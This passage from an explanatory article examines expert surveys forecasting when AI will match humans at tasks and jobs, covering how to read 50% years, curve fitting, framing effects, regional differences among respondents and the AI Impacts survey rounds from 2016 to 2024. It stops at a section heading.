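# Expert surveys on when AI will do human tasks and jobs, and how the public reads them

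## What the surveys ask and the terms needed to read them

Expert surveys on AI timelines ask researchers to estimate when machines will be able to do particular tasks, particular jobs or all human work. The AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest known one in 1972. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list maintained by the Berkeley research project AI Impacts, had 20 entries by January 2024. The answers usually reach the public as a single year or a number of years. For example, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that AI researchers see "a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks in 45 years". To interpret that sentence correctly, readers need to know whose belief it is, what event has the 50% chance, when the 45 years began, and what the respondents had to assume.

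Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at one of two machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them, or 21%, replied. Each person who got this question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves to get what they called the aggregate forecast. Suppose three people put the chance of some event by 2061 at 90%, 45% and 15%. The mean is 50%, so "researchers see a 50% chance" would fairly describe the group, even though none of the three gave that figure.

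The 50% is also a degree of belief, meaning how confident respondents felt, because there are no past arrivals of human-level AI from which to calculate a frequency. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the same survey, that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill.

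"All tasks" refers to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which respondents saw defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition covers plumbing and surgery as well as writing, and it excludes machines that do the work well but cost more than human workers. Respondents had to disregard anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member.

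The 45 years run from 2016, when the researchers filled in the questionnaire, so the date is 2061, which is also the year AI Impacts gives in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Counting from 2026 instead would give a date ten years too late. The forecast also assumes that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This makes it a conditional forecast, one that applies only if a stated condition is met, and leaving out the condition overstates the chance. For example, if there is a 10% risk that war or collapse halts research and so rules out HLMI by 2061, a conditional 50% chance becomes an unconditional 45% (0.9 × 0.5).

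### Curves, 50% years and ranges

Each respondent's curve and the average of those curves are cumulative probability curves. They show the chance that the event will have happened by each future year, so they never fall. The 2016 aggregate for HLMI reached 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. The group therefore gave HLMI a 40% chance of arriving between those years and a 50% chance of arriving later.

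"Later" should include "never", but the curves that these researchers fit can't easily allow for that, because they are gamma distributions, which always climb towards 100% eventually. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used the same distribution in *Forecasting AI Progress* and warn that a respondent may well think HLMI will never come, so readers should treat the far end of the curves with care. They still prefer curves to single dates, because a curve gives a probability for every date. If a forecaster thought an event likely by 7 July and it happened on 14 July, a yes-or-no score would mark the forecast as wrong although it was nearly right.

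Researchers collect the points for a curve in two ways. In the fixed-years format, respondents estimate the chance that an event will happen by a given year ("how likely is this within 20 years?"). In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimate when the event will reach a given chance ("in how many years will this be 50% likely?"). Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities format produced timelines 57% shorter, though a perfectly consistent respondent would give the same curve in both formats. A difference caused by wording or format, when the event is the same, is called a framing effect. The published curves pool the two formats because no one has shown which gives more accurate forecasts.

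The 50% year is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, and the event is as likely to miss it as to meet it. Take a forecaster whose probabilities are sound and who gives 50% years for 20 separate milestones, a milestone being a single task or job such as folding laundry or driving a truck. About ten of the 20 should arrive by their 50% years and about ten should not. One missed date is therefore no evidence of a bad forecast, and if all 20 milestones arrived on time the forecaster would look too cautious. (A real count could stray well away from ten without discrediting anyone, because one advance can bring several milestones forward together.)

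Timeline charts usually add a bar around the 50% year. Suppose a curve reaches 25% in 2028, 50% in 2033 and 75% in 2045. The chart shows a dot at 2033 and a bar from 2028 to 2045, the 25–75% range. A quarter of the probability lies before the bar and a quarter after it, so a sound forecaster's bars should miss the event half the time. Most people would expect a bar with two firm ends to contain the event much more often than that.

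The bar shows how unsure the respondents are about the event. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the average might have differed with another random sample from the same population. The same papers draw this interval as a band around the aggregate curve. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew from 738 people to 2,778. Grace and colleagues add that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

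The median is easy to confuse with the 50% year. The median of a group is the middle answer when all answers are put in order. If five people give 2035, 2040, 2050, 2080 and 2300 as their 50% years, the median is 2050, but the mean is 2101 because the one very late answer raises it. Late answers also raised the mean in the larger survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), where respondents could pick any year up to 5000. The median of their 50% years was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Both figures leave out the people who ticked "never", who made up 4.1% of respondents for the 50% year and 16.5% for the 90% year. A median could have included them by ranking "never" after every year, which would have moved the dates later, if at all.

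### Able to do the work, used for it, and people out of work

In the 2023 survey, a task was feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", and respondents had to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. The surveys' dates for tasks concern only what a laboratory could do. If by 2030 one of these laboratories could build a robot that folds laundry as well as a hotel's staff do, the milestone is met, even if the laboratory never builds one. Hotels will use such robots only when somebody sells them, they work in an ordinary laundry room and they cost less than the staff. Whether the staff then lose their jobs depends on other things, such as what else they do and whether cheaper laundry leads hotels to wash more of it.

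The definition of HLMI goes somewhat further by including cost ("more cheaply"), and so does the companion question about jobs. That question is about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, meaning "machines could be built" to do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Cheaper machines can exist for years before employers install them, and both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

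Published summaries sometimes blur the difference between when jobs could be automated and when they will be. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues write in their abstract that researchers see a 50% chance "of automating all human jobs in 120 years". The respondents were asked when machines could be built to do every job, but an ordinary reader would take the phrase as a forecast that nobody will have a job. Every answer they gave is consistent with most people still going to work after such machines exist. The 120 years is also much longer than the 45 years given for all tasks, and the researchers who run the survey have not been able to explain the gap.

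### Human-level AI from 2009 to 2026

Early surveys were small and drew on enthusiasts. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, human-like ability. They asked about four milestones, one of which was superhuman ability. For the other three, the median 50% year was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize.

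Later lists give only the 2040 date, and the question behind it was unclear. Some participants asked which Turing test was meant, and the interviewers steered them towards a one-hour version because chatbots might pass a five-minute one through tricks. Respondents also disagreed about which milestone was harder. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes one who thought the Turing test harder than Nobel-level science, since a machine clever enough for the science would have to hide its superiority to pass as a person. AI Impacts' summary of the study, *AGI-09 Survey*, cautions that the sample is probably skewed, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to attend a conference on building it.

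Müller and Bostrom surveyed a broader range of people in 2012 and 2013, writing to 549 in four groups and receiving 170 replies. They asked about a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They also called this HLMI, but the term describes a weaker machine in their paper than in the AI Impacts surveys. They later wondered whether they should have defined "most", since most professions are not the same as the professions most people work in.

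Their headline 50% year, 2040, owes a good deal to who replied. Attendees of AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses and had a median of 2040. The other groups came out later: 2048 for attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 both for members of the Greek AI association and for a set of the 100 most cited AI authors. (AI Impacts' list has 2040 for the most cited authors as well, apparently through a copying slip, since all three dates in that row are the ones for the four groups together.)

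The 2016 survey of conference authors put the 50% year at 2061, 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's survey had. Grace and colleagues based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's but acknowledged that theirs was harder to satisfy, and they expected the older version to yield earlier dates, other things being equal. The surveys also differed in whom they asked and how they calculated the 50% year. The 2016 respondents were machine-learning authors at large, and their 50% year came from averaged curves, while Müller and Bostrom took the median of individual answers. Müller and Bostrom's two groups of ordinary AI researchers had already said 2050, which suggests that the mix of respondents accounts for perhaps half of the difference, but this is weak evidence because those groups had only 26 and 29 members.

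Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise in late 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, received 524 replies and could use 296 for the forecasts. They set a slightly lower threshold for these new respondents: machines collectively had to be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 50% year was 2060. They also reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method of combining curves and got 2058, where Grace and colleagues had published 2061. They took the closeness of 2058 and 2060 as a sign that expert opinion was stable.

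The matching dates may instead conceal a drift towards later dates, since an easier target should have produced an earlier date if opinion had not changed. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they also put the original definition again to people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift is not statistically significant. Alternatively, respondents may pay little attention to the details of a definition and answer some general question about human-level AI.

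Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its June 2026 paper, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives forecasts for a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the year by which it is 50% likely. Treating those two medians as one person's answers gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

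| Survey and fieldwork | Work the machine must do | Human it must match or beat | Cost | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Conversation in a Turing test | Anyone it can pass for | No limit | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | Typical human | No limit | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | Human workers | Below human cost | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid for the task | No limit | 2060 |
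| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates in the table's last column do not show that experts grew more cautious after 2013 and bolder again by 2026, because the definitions in the middle columns differ. Nor can those definitions be ranked from easy to hard. The 2026 panel's system has to outperform much better workers than the 2016 machine does, but it doesn't have to do physical work and may cost five times as much as the people it outperforms. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years would therefore not make the 2016 and 2026 surveys' dates comparable.

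The AI Impacts surveys come closest to a true series because they have kept the same HLMI wording since 2016. Their 50% year had moved earlier, to 2042, by the December 2024 round, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

Specialists mix up the definitions too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, quotes Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which refers to "most human professions" and a "typical human", as the one used in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The 2023 respondents gave dates for machines doing every task at lower cost than human workers.

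## The 2016 survey and its timeline chart

The survey that gave the 2061 date for HLMI also produced a timeline chart, with a circle and a bar for each of 18 tasks, several jobs and HLMI itself. Grace and colleagues ran the survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016. They invited 1,634 authors from the two conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views on it might otherwise have been the most likely to reply. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and every tenth respondent got $250.

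The survey had too many questions to answer in twelve minutes, so each person saw a random selection. Most respondents forecast when HLMI would arrive. A smaller group was asked about four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then about all occupations together, and the date they gave for all occupations was much later than the one for HLMI. Each respondent also saw four of the survey's 32 milestones. Between 24 and 52 people answered for each milestone, giving 1,200 sets of answers in total, as many as 300 people would give at four each.

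A third of these people told Grace and colleagues they had thought little or very little about when HLMI or something like it would arrive, and only 8% had thought about it a great deal.

### From three answers to a circle and a bar

Half of the respondents answered in the fixed-probabilities format, for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answered in the fixed-years format. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, lists 10, 20 and 50 years ahead for this format, but the published paper lists 25 years instead of 20. "Feasible" had the same meaning as in the 2023 survey.

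Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. Two numbers define a gamma curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. For each respondent, they chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between its probabilities and the respondent's at the three points.

A respondent who gave the median answers about good machine translation would see a 10% chance of it after three years, 50% after seven and 90% after 15. One gamma curve gives 11%, 50% and 92% at those dates. The fit is close but not exact, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points.

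Some fits are much worse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the 2023 round of the survey, which used the same method. One respondent had given the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, cutting the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Respondents could not object to such distortions because they typed in numbers and never saw their curves. When Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, the result for the group changed very little, so the distortions had little effect on the published dates.

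Grace and colleagues combined the respondents' curves by taking the mean of their probabilities for each future year. On the chart, a circle marks the year the combined curve reaches 50%, and a bar runs from the year it reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%.

### The same steps with three people

Suppose three people, A, B and C, forecast the same milestone, and their 50% years are 10, 40 and 200 years away. Give each of them an exponential curve, the simplest kind of gamma curve, on which the chance that the event is still to come halves at a fixed interval. For A the interval is ten years, so A gives the milestone a 50% chance by year 10, 75% by year 20 and 87.5% by year 30. In general, a person whose 50% year is *m* years away gives the event a chance of 1 − 2^(−t/m) within *t* years. The group's curve is the mean of the three:

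F(t) = 1 − (2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/40) + 2^(−t/200)) / 3

This curve crosses 25%, 50% and 75% after about 11, 36 and 128 years.

| Years after the survey | A's probability | B's probability | C's probability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 53% | 17% | 4% | 25% |
| 36 | 92% | 46% | 12% | 50% |
| 128 | Over 99% | 89% | 36% | 75% |

The chart would show a circle at 36 years and a bar from 11 to 128. Nobody in the group puts the chance of the milestone arriving within 36 years at exactly 50%. A is nearly sure it will have arrived by then, B gives it a 46% chance, and C thinks it very unlikely. A headline saying that experts expect the milestone in 36 years would not match any of their forecasts.

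The bar isn't any one person's forecast either. A's bar would run from year 4 to year 20, B's from 17 to 80 and C's from 83 to 400, so A's and C's don't overlap. The group's bar combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement among the three, and a reader can't tell how much of its length comes from each. If all three had the same exponential curve with a 50% year of 36, the circle would stay where it is and the bar would run from 15 to 72, entirely because of individual uncertainty. If instead A were certain of year 10, B of year 40 and C of year 200, the bar would run from 10 to 200, entirely because of disagreement.

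The late end of the bar depends heavily on the most sceptical person. If C's 50% year were 2,000 years away instead of 200, the circle would move only from 36 to 44, but the late end of the bar would move from 128 to 830.

Taking the median probability in each year, instead of the mean, would prevent such jumps. The middle curve in the example is always B's, so the circle would sit at 40 and the bar would run from 17 to 80 however late C's date was. But C's doubts would then hardly count. In the 2023 data, too, Adamczewski found that medians gave narrower forecasts than means. He uses the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. He is far more confident that a chart should show the spread of individual curves, for instance by shading the middle half of them, so that readers can see the disagreement separately.

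### Six lines of the chart in words

The abstract of the paper by Grace and colleagues lists six dates from the chart: 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in retail, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for working as a surgeon. It gives them as examples of what AI will do "in the next ten years", but only the first two fall within ten years of the survey, and the date for surgery is 37 years after it. The abstract also puts "by" before each date, which makes it sound like a deadline, although each is the year when the forecast probability reaches 50%.

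The translation line shows that 42 respondents, on average, gave a 50% chance that by 2024 a leading laboratory could build a system that translates about as well as an untrained but fluent speaker of both languages. It would have to handle most types of text and most popular languages. The essay line shows that another 42 responses gave a 50% chance that by 2026 a system could write a history class essay that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism detector.

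The chart's estimate for writing a bestseller, based on answers from 27 people, is an even chance by 2049 that AI could write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* list. Zhang and colleagues report the 2016 survey's date for this milestone as 2059. They may have combined the answers by their own method, as they did for the 2016 answers on HLMI, or one of the two dates may be an error.

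The dates for truck driving, retail and surgery come from the question about occupations, which, like the one about HLMI, required machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers. The averaged curves gave a 50% chance of this by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. The chart puts these dates on the same time axis as those for tasks, which had no cost limit. A translation program could meet the translation milestone however much it cost per page, but a robot truck that cost more than a driver's wages would not meet the one for truck drivers.

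The dates also combine answers from the two question formats. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, gives the median answers for each format separately.

| Line on the chart | Published 50% year | Median 50% year, from people asked for years | Median chance by 2036, from people asked for chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2024 | 2023 | 65% |
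| High-school essay | 2026 | 2023 | 50% |
| Truck driver | 2027 | 2026 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 2029–30 | 60% |
| Bestseller | 2049 | 2046 | 25% |
| Surgeon | 2053 | 2046 | 20% |

The circle on the essay line marks 2026, but the chart doesn't show that the two question formats gave dates 13 years apart. The median person asked for a year put the even chance at 2023, while the median person asked for probabilities reached 50% only for 2036. The bestseller answers diverge for later dates. People asked for years typically put a 90% chance at 2066, but people asked for the chance by 2066 typically gave 62.5%. For truck driving, both formats gave an even chance in 2026.

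The chart's title calls the dates "median estimates", which is also easy to misread. "Median" here means the 50% point of the averaged curve, not the middle person's answer, as the paper's first author explains in a blog post, *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017). For HLMI, the middle answer among people asked to give a number of years was 40 years, against 45 on the averaged curve, which is why some accounts of the survey give 2057 and others 2061. AI Impacts published a second chart, *2016 ESPAI Narrow AI task forecast timeline*, which does use middle answers. It marks the median dates for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, so neither its dots nor its spans should match those on the paper's chart.

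According to the paper's caption, the bars show "the uncertainty of survey respondents, not estimation uncertainty". A confidence interval measures the second kind. Grace and colleagues calculated one for the HLMI curve by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample from their respondents, allowing the same person to be picked more than once, recalculated the curve, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the curve varied. Resampling A, B and C in the same way could pick A three times, which would put the circle at year 10, or C three times, which would put it at year 200.

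With 27 or 42 people the circle would move far less, but the timeline chart doesn't show by how much. A difference of a year or two between two circles, such as the one between essays and truck driving, may therefore mean nothing.

Grace and colleagues also report that respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be reached within ten years. What they counted was the number of milestones with a 50% year no more than ten years away. The number a group expects to see reached is a different quantity, the sum of its probabilities. Twenty milestones with a 55% chance each would give an expected total of 11, and all 20 would count as "expected". Adding up the median ten-year chances for all 32 milestones, as the people asked for probabilities gave them, yields about 13. (The people asked for years were more optimistic, so the total for everyone would be somewhat higher.)

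### What the short labels leave out

Grace and colleagues chose the 18 tasks on the chart because a short label could describe them accurately. They dropped the other 14, such as translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text. None of the omitted tasks has a 50% year later than 2033, so the choice did not hide any distant dates. But even the chart's labels are much shorter than the survey questions and leave out most of what makes the tasks difficult.

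| Task on the chart | 50% year | What the machine had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2022 | Fold as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee |
| StarCraft | 2022 | Beat the best players of StarCraft 2 at least half the time, working from a video of the screen |
| Telephone banking | 2024 | Match human operators, one-off requests included, without annoying customers more than they do |
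| Read text aloud | 2025 | Produce a recording that an expert listener cannot tell from a voice actor's |
| 5 km race | 2028 | Beat the fastest human runners through city streets in a two-legged robot body |
| Go | 2034 | Beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played |
| Mathematics research | 2059 | Routinely prove theorems fit for today's top journals, and come up with the theorems too |

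According to the caption, every milestone is for AI to match or surpass "human expert/professional performance", but the full question wordings contradict this for several tasks. Translation requires the level of an amateur, transcription that of "a typical human" and laundry that of a median shop employee. Other tasks go well beyond ordinary professional work, since most professional runners could not win the 5 km race and most mathematicians do not routinely publish in the top journals. A reader with only the chart and caption would overestimate how capable the translation system must be and underestimate how capable the mathematical one must be.

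Go shows why such details matter. The chart's date of 2034 is for a program that learns from as few games as a human player does. Without that condition, the date would look absurd, because the program AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey began. According to the questionnaire, AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 Lee had played in his life. The chart's label includes the condition in brackets, as "same training as human", and a news graphic that left it out would change the forecast completely.

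The StarCraft wording is incomplete even in the paper, where the entry in the list of milestones breaks off after "at least 50", probably because the typesetting software treated the percent sign as the start of a comment. The questionnaire that AI Impacts published includes the missing words, "of the time, given a video of the screen". Under that condition, a program that received the positions of all units directly from the game's software, rather than from the video, would not satisfy the question, however often it won.

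Similar labels on the chart can also stand for very different amounts of work. "Math research" is a single task, proving publishable theorems, while "AI researcher" is an occupation that includes everything a person in the job has to do. AI Impacts therefore warns against concluding from the later date for "AI researcher" that experts think AI research is harder to automate than mathematics. If the survey had asked about mathematicians as an occupation, the date for them should have been later than the one for proving theorems.

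The "Bestseller" item is ambiguous even in its full wording. "Good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" could refer to the quality of the writing or to sales, since books reach the list by selling, and a famous author's name sells books. Two respondents who read it differently might give dates many years apart while agreeing about the technology, and their disagreement would then look like uncertainty about AI in the averaged curve.

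### Whose forecasts the averages combine

Forecasts differed widely depending on where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Grace and colleagues calculated a separate HLMI curve for each region. The curve for the 68 people who had studied in Asia reached 50% after 30 years, in 2046, while the curve for the 64 who had studied in North America reached it after 74 years, in 2090. This 44-year gap is about twice the gap between the 2040 date from Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2061 date from this one.

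The two countries with the most respondents show the same pattern, with 28 years for China (36 people) and 76 for the United States (53 people). These figures group respondents by where they went to university, which is only a rough guide to background. Many who studied in Asia now live elsewhere, so the figures do not compare people working in Asia with people working in America. Grace and colleagues do not explain the gap.

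For individual jobs the gap varies a good deal.

| 50% year, in years from 2016 | Studied in Asia | Studied in Europe | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |

(These figures are from the journal version. The preprint by Grace and colleagues has misplaced labels, so surgeons appear to be automated decades before truck drivers, which contradicts the dates in the paper's abstract.) People who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America for all four jobs, but the difference for truck drivers was under five months. Those who had studied in Europe gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons, and the earliest for AI researchers. General optimism about AI in one region would not produce this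 pattern by itself, but chance may have, since only a minority of respondents answered the questions about jobs and each regional group must have been small.

Because of the regional gap, the 2061 date depends on who publishes at two conferences. Suppose forecasts follow exponential curves like those in the example above, with one group's curve reaching 50% after 30 years and another's after 74. If the groups are equal in size, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 46 years, close to the survey's actual 45. With the same individual forecasts, it would take about 37 years if three-quarters of the people belonged to the first group and 58 if three-quarters belonged to the second.

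Seniority and citations made no clear difference to the forecasts. Grace and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed, on the number of years until each person's 50% year for HLMI. That wait was about 2.9 times as long for researchers who had studied in North America as for those who had studied in Asia (95% confidence interval roughly 1.9 to 4.3). The estimates for citations and for years in the field were small, and estimates at least that large would turn up by chance nearly half the time if there were no effect. Experience may still matter, but these results don't support the idea that the most eminent researchers share a different view that is hidden by the average.

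Grace and colleagues also checked whether the 21% who replied resembled the rest. They looked up public profiles for 406 respondents (they do not explain why this is more than the 352 who replied) and for 399 randomly chosen authors who had not replied. The respondents had spent less time in the field, 8.6 years on average against 11.1, and had fewer citations, 2,741 against 4,528. Neither characteristic was associated with noticeably earlier or later dates, so the shortage of senior people probably had little effect on the forecasts.

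The regional mix could matter more, but it was similar in the two groups. In Asia, the share who had studied there was 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents, and in North America it was 25% of respondents and 22% of non-respondents. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the HLMI date would have been slightly earlier if everyone had responded. Profiles cannot show whether people with unusual opinions about AI were more willing to reply, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

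The respondents seem not to have known how much their forecasts differed. The survey asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and Grace reports that more than half chose "not much".

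## The repeat surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts has asked new groups of researchers almost the same questions three times since 2016. In 2022 it contacted authors from the same two conferences as in 2016. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, which brought in about four times as many respondents, and it used the same six venues in 2024.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
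| Fieldwork | May–June 2016 | June–August 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Publication | May 2017 | August 2022 | January 2024 | September 2026 |
| Invitations | 1,634 | About 4,300 | 20,066 | 19,874 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 10% year for HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | — |
| 50% year for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 10% year for FAOL | 2036 | — | 2037 | — |
| 50% year for FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

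(A dash marks a figure that the published summaries leave out.)

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio. AI Impacts' short notice of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also gives the number of respondents. AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but that can't be right because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

In 2024, 10% of those invited replied, or 2,052 people. The researchers then removed 472 of these respondents, nearly a quarter, whom they had invited by mistake. The 15% response rate usually given for 2023 counts only the 18,459 addresses that worked, out of 20,066, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). As a share of all the addresses it would be 14%, so the drop to 10% was a little smaller than it looks.

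Some of the dates vary between sources, though the differences matter little for events so far away. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and Portfolio still uses that year. Grace and colleagues changed it to 2060 after small corrections to their code and data cleaning, so some accounts say the HLMI date moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and others say 13. The 2016 survey's date for FAOL is 2138 using the exact figure of 122 years, or 2136 using the abstract's rounded 120. For 2023, Adamczewski reran the published method on the FAOL answers and got 2110, six years earlier than the paper's 2116.

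### Twenty-one months between answers and results

The 2023 results came out about three months after the fieldwork, but the 2024 results took 21 months. In July 2025 AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked other forum users for surveys from 2024 or 2025, and Grace replied about the 2024 round, which was still unpublished. On 31 October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long defence of the survey's methods, that the results were "coming soon", and they appeared eleven months later.

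In the meantime, the latest expert date available to the public was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, still gives 2047 and the 13-year shift as the newest results from this series, although by then AI Impacts had held answers pointing to 2042 for 16 months.

The 2042 date was already old when it was published. In the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the 50% year for HLMI moved five years closer. If it had kept that pace for another 21 months, it would have reached about 2034 or 2035 by September 2026. This is only an illustration, because the date has never moved at a steady pace. It moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years over the next 14 months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

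Researchers asked in September 2026 might have given an earlier date than 2042. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. People who have just been surprised by fast progress tend to give earlier dates, as respondents seem to have done in 2023.

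The delay also meant that the expected wait was out of date when it was published. Portfolio reports that the wait fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024, but by the time anyone could read this, the forecast year, 2042, was only 16 years away. The delay doesn't affect the comparison between 2023 and 2024 in this way, because it doesn't change what either group answered.

### What moved between the rounds

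Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% year moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 individual tasks in both surveys. The 50% year for these moved only one year earlier on average, becoming earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. It seems odd that researchers' forecasts for machines doing all tasks or jobs changed so much more than their forecasts for individual tasks.

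Part of the explanation is that most of the tasks were already expected soon. Nearly all of the 39 tasks in the 2023 round were given at least a 50% chance of being done by AI within ten years, though one sentence in the preprint puts the number of exceptions at four and another lists six. A task expected in six years cannot move 13 years closer, so it makes more sense to compare each change as a proportion of the original wait.

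| Round | Years until 50% chance of HLMI | Change in wait | Years until 50% chance of FAOL | Change in wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | | 122 | |
| 2022 | 38 | −16% | 142 | +16% |
| 2023 | 24 | −37% | 93 | −35% |
| 2024 | 18 | −25% | 74 | −20% |

In these terms, the 13-year shift for HLMI and the 48-year shift for FAOL are about the same size. If the 2022 group expected a task in eight years, in August 2030, and the 2023 group expected it one year earlier, in August 2029, the wait from October 2023 was five years and ten months, or 27% shorter. That is much closer to the 37% for HLMI than one year is to 13. But comparing proportions only partly resolves the puzzle, because the 14 months between the surveys account for more than half of the reduction in the task's wait and only about a twelfth of the reduction in HLMI's.

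Most of the tasks that can be compared between the 2016 and 2023 surveys had later predicted dates in 2023. This was unavoidable for some tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at StarCraft, because the 2016 chart put both at 2022 and people answering in October 2023 had to count forward from 2023. Grace and colleagues also kept every old task in the questionnaire, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. Dates for distant tasks could move earlier. The 2016 date for proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals was 2059, but the 2023 group expected this in 22 years, or 2045.

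The HLMI forecast changed in a similar way. Between 2016 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved from 2025 to 2027, while the year for a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2047. This narrowed the gap between the two from 36 years to 20. Researchers had come to think HLMI was slightly less likely within a few years but considerably more likely within a few decades.

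The respondents may have expected progress to speed up, which would make their answers consistent. Or they may have based their date for HLMI on a general impression of how fast AI was moving, which ChatGPT had just changed, rather than working it out from the tasks. Two dates from the 2023 survey are weak evidence for the second explanation. The group expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050, three years after its date for machines that do every task better than human workers. The two dates are logically compatible, because human workers haven't solved those problems either, but someone who had thought through the list of tasks would probably not have expected them in that order.

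The change in opinion between 2022 and 2023 was probably real, even though the 2023 round drew on four more venues. Grace and colleagues found that the wider sample had not made a notable difference. Respondents who gave the probability of HLMI by fixed years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each fixed probability put it 17 years away. Even 34 years was shorter than the 2022 estimate that combined both formats.

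The change between 2016 and 2022 is harder to interpret. The date for HLMI came one year closer, while the date for FAOL moved 26 years further away. A reader could conclude that opinion had barely changed or that researchers had become much more sceptical, depending on which date they looked at. The FAOL dates come from smaller groups, so chance may account for some of the difference.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers

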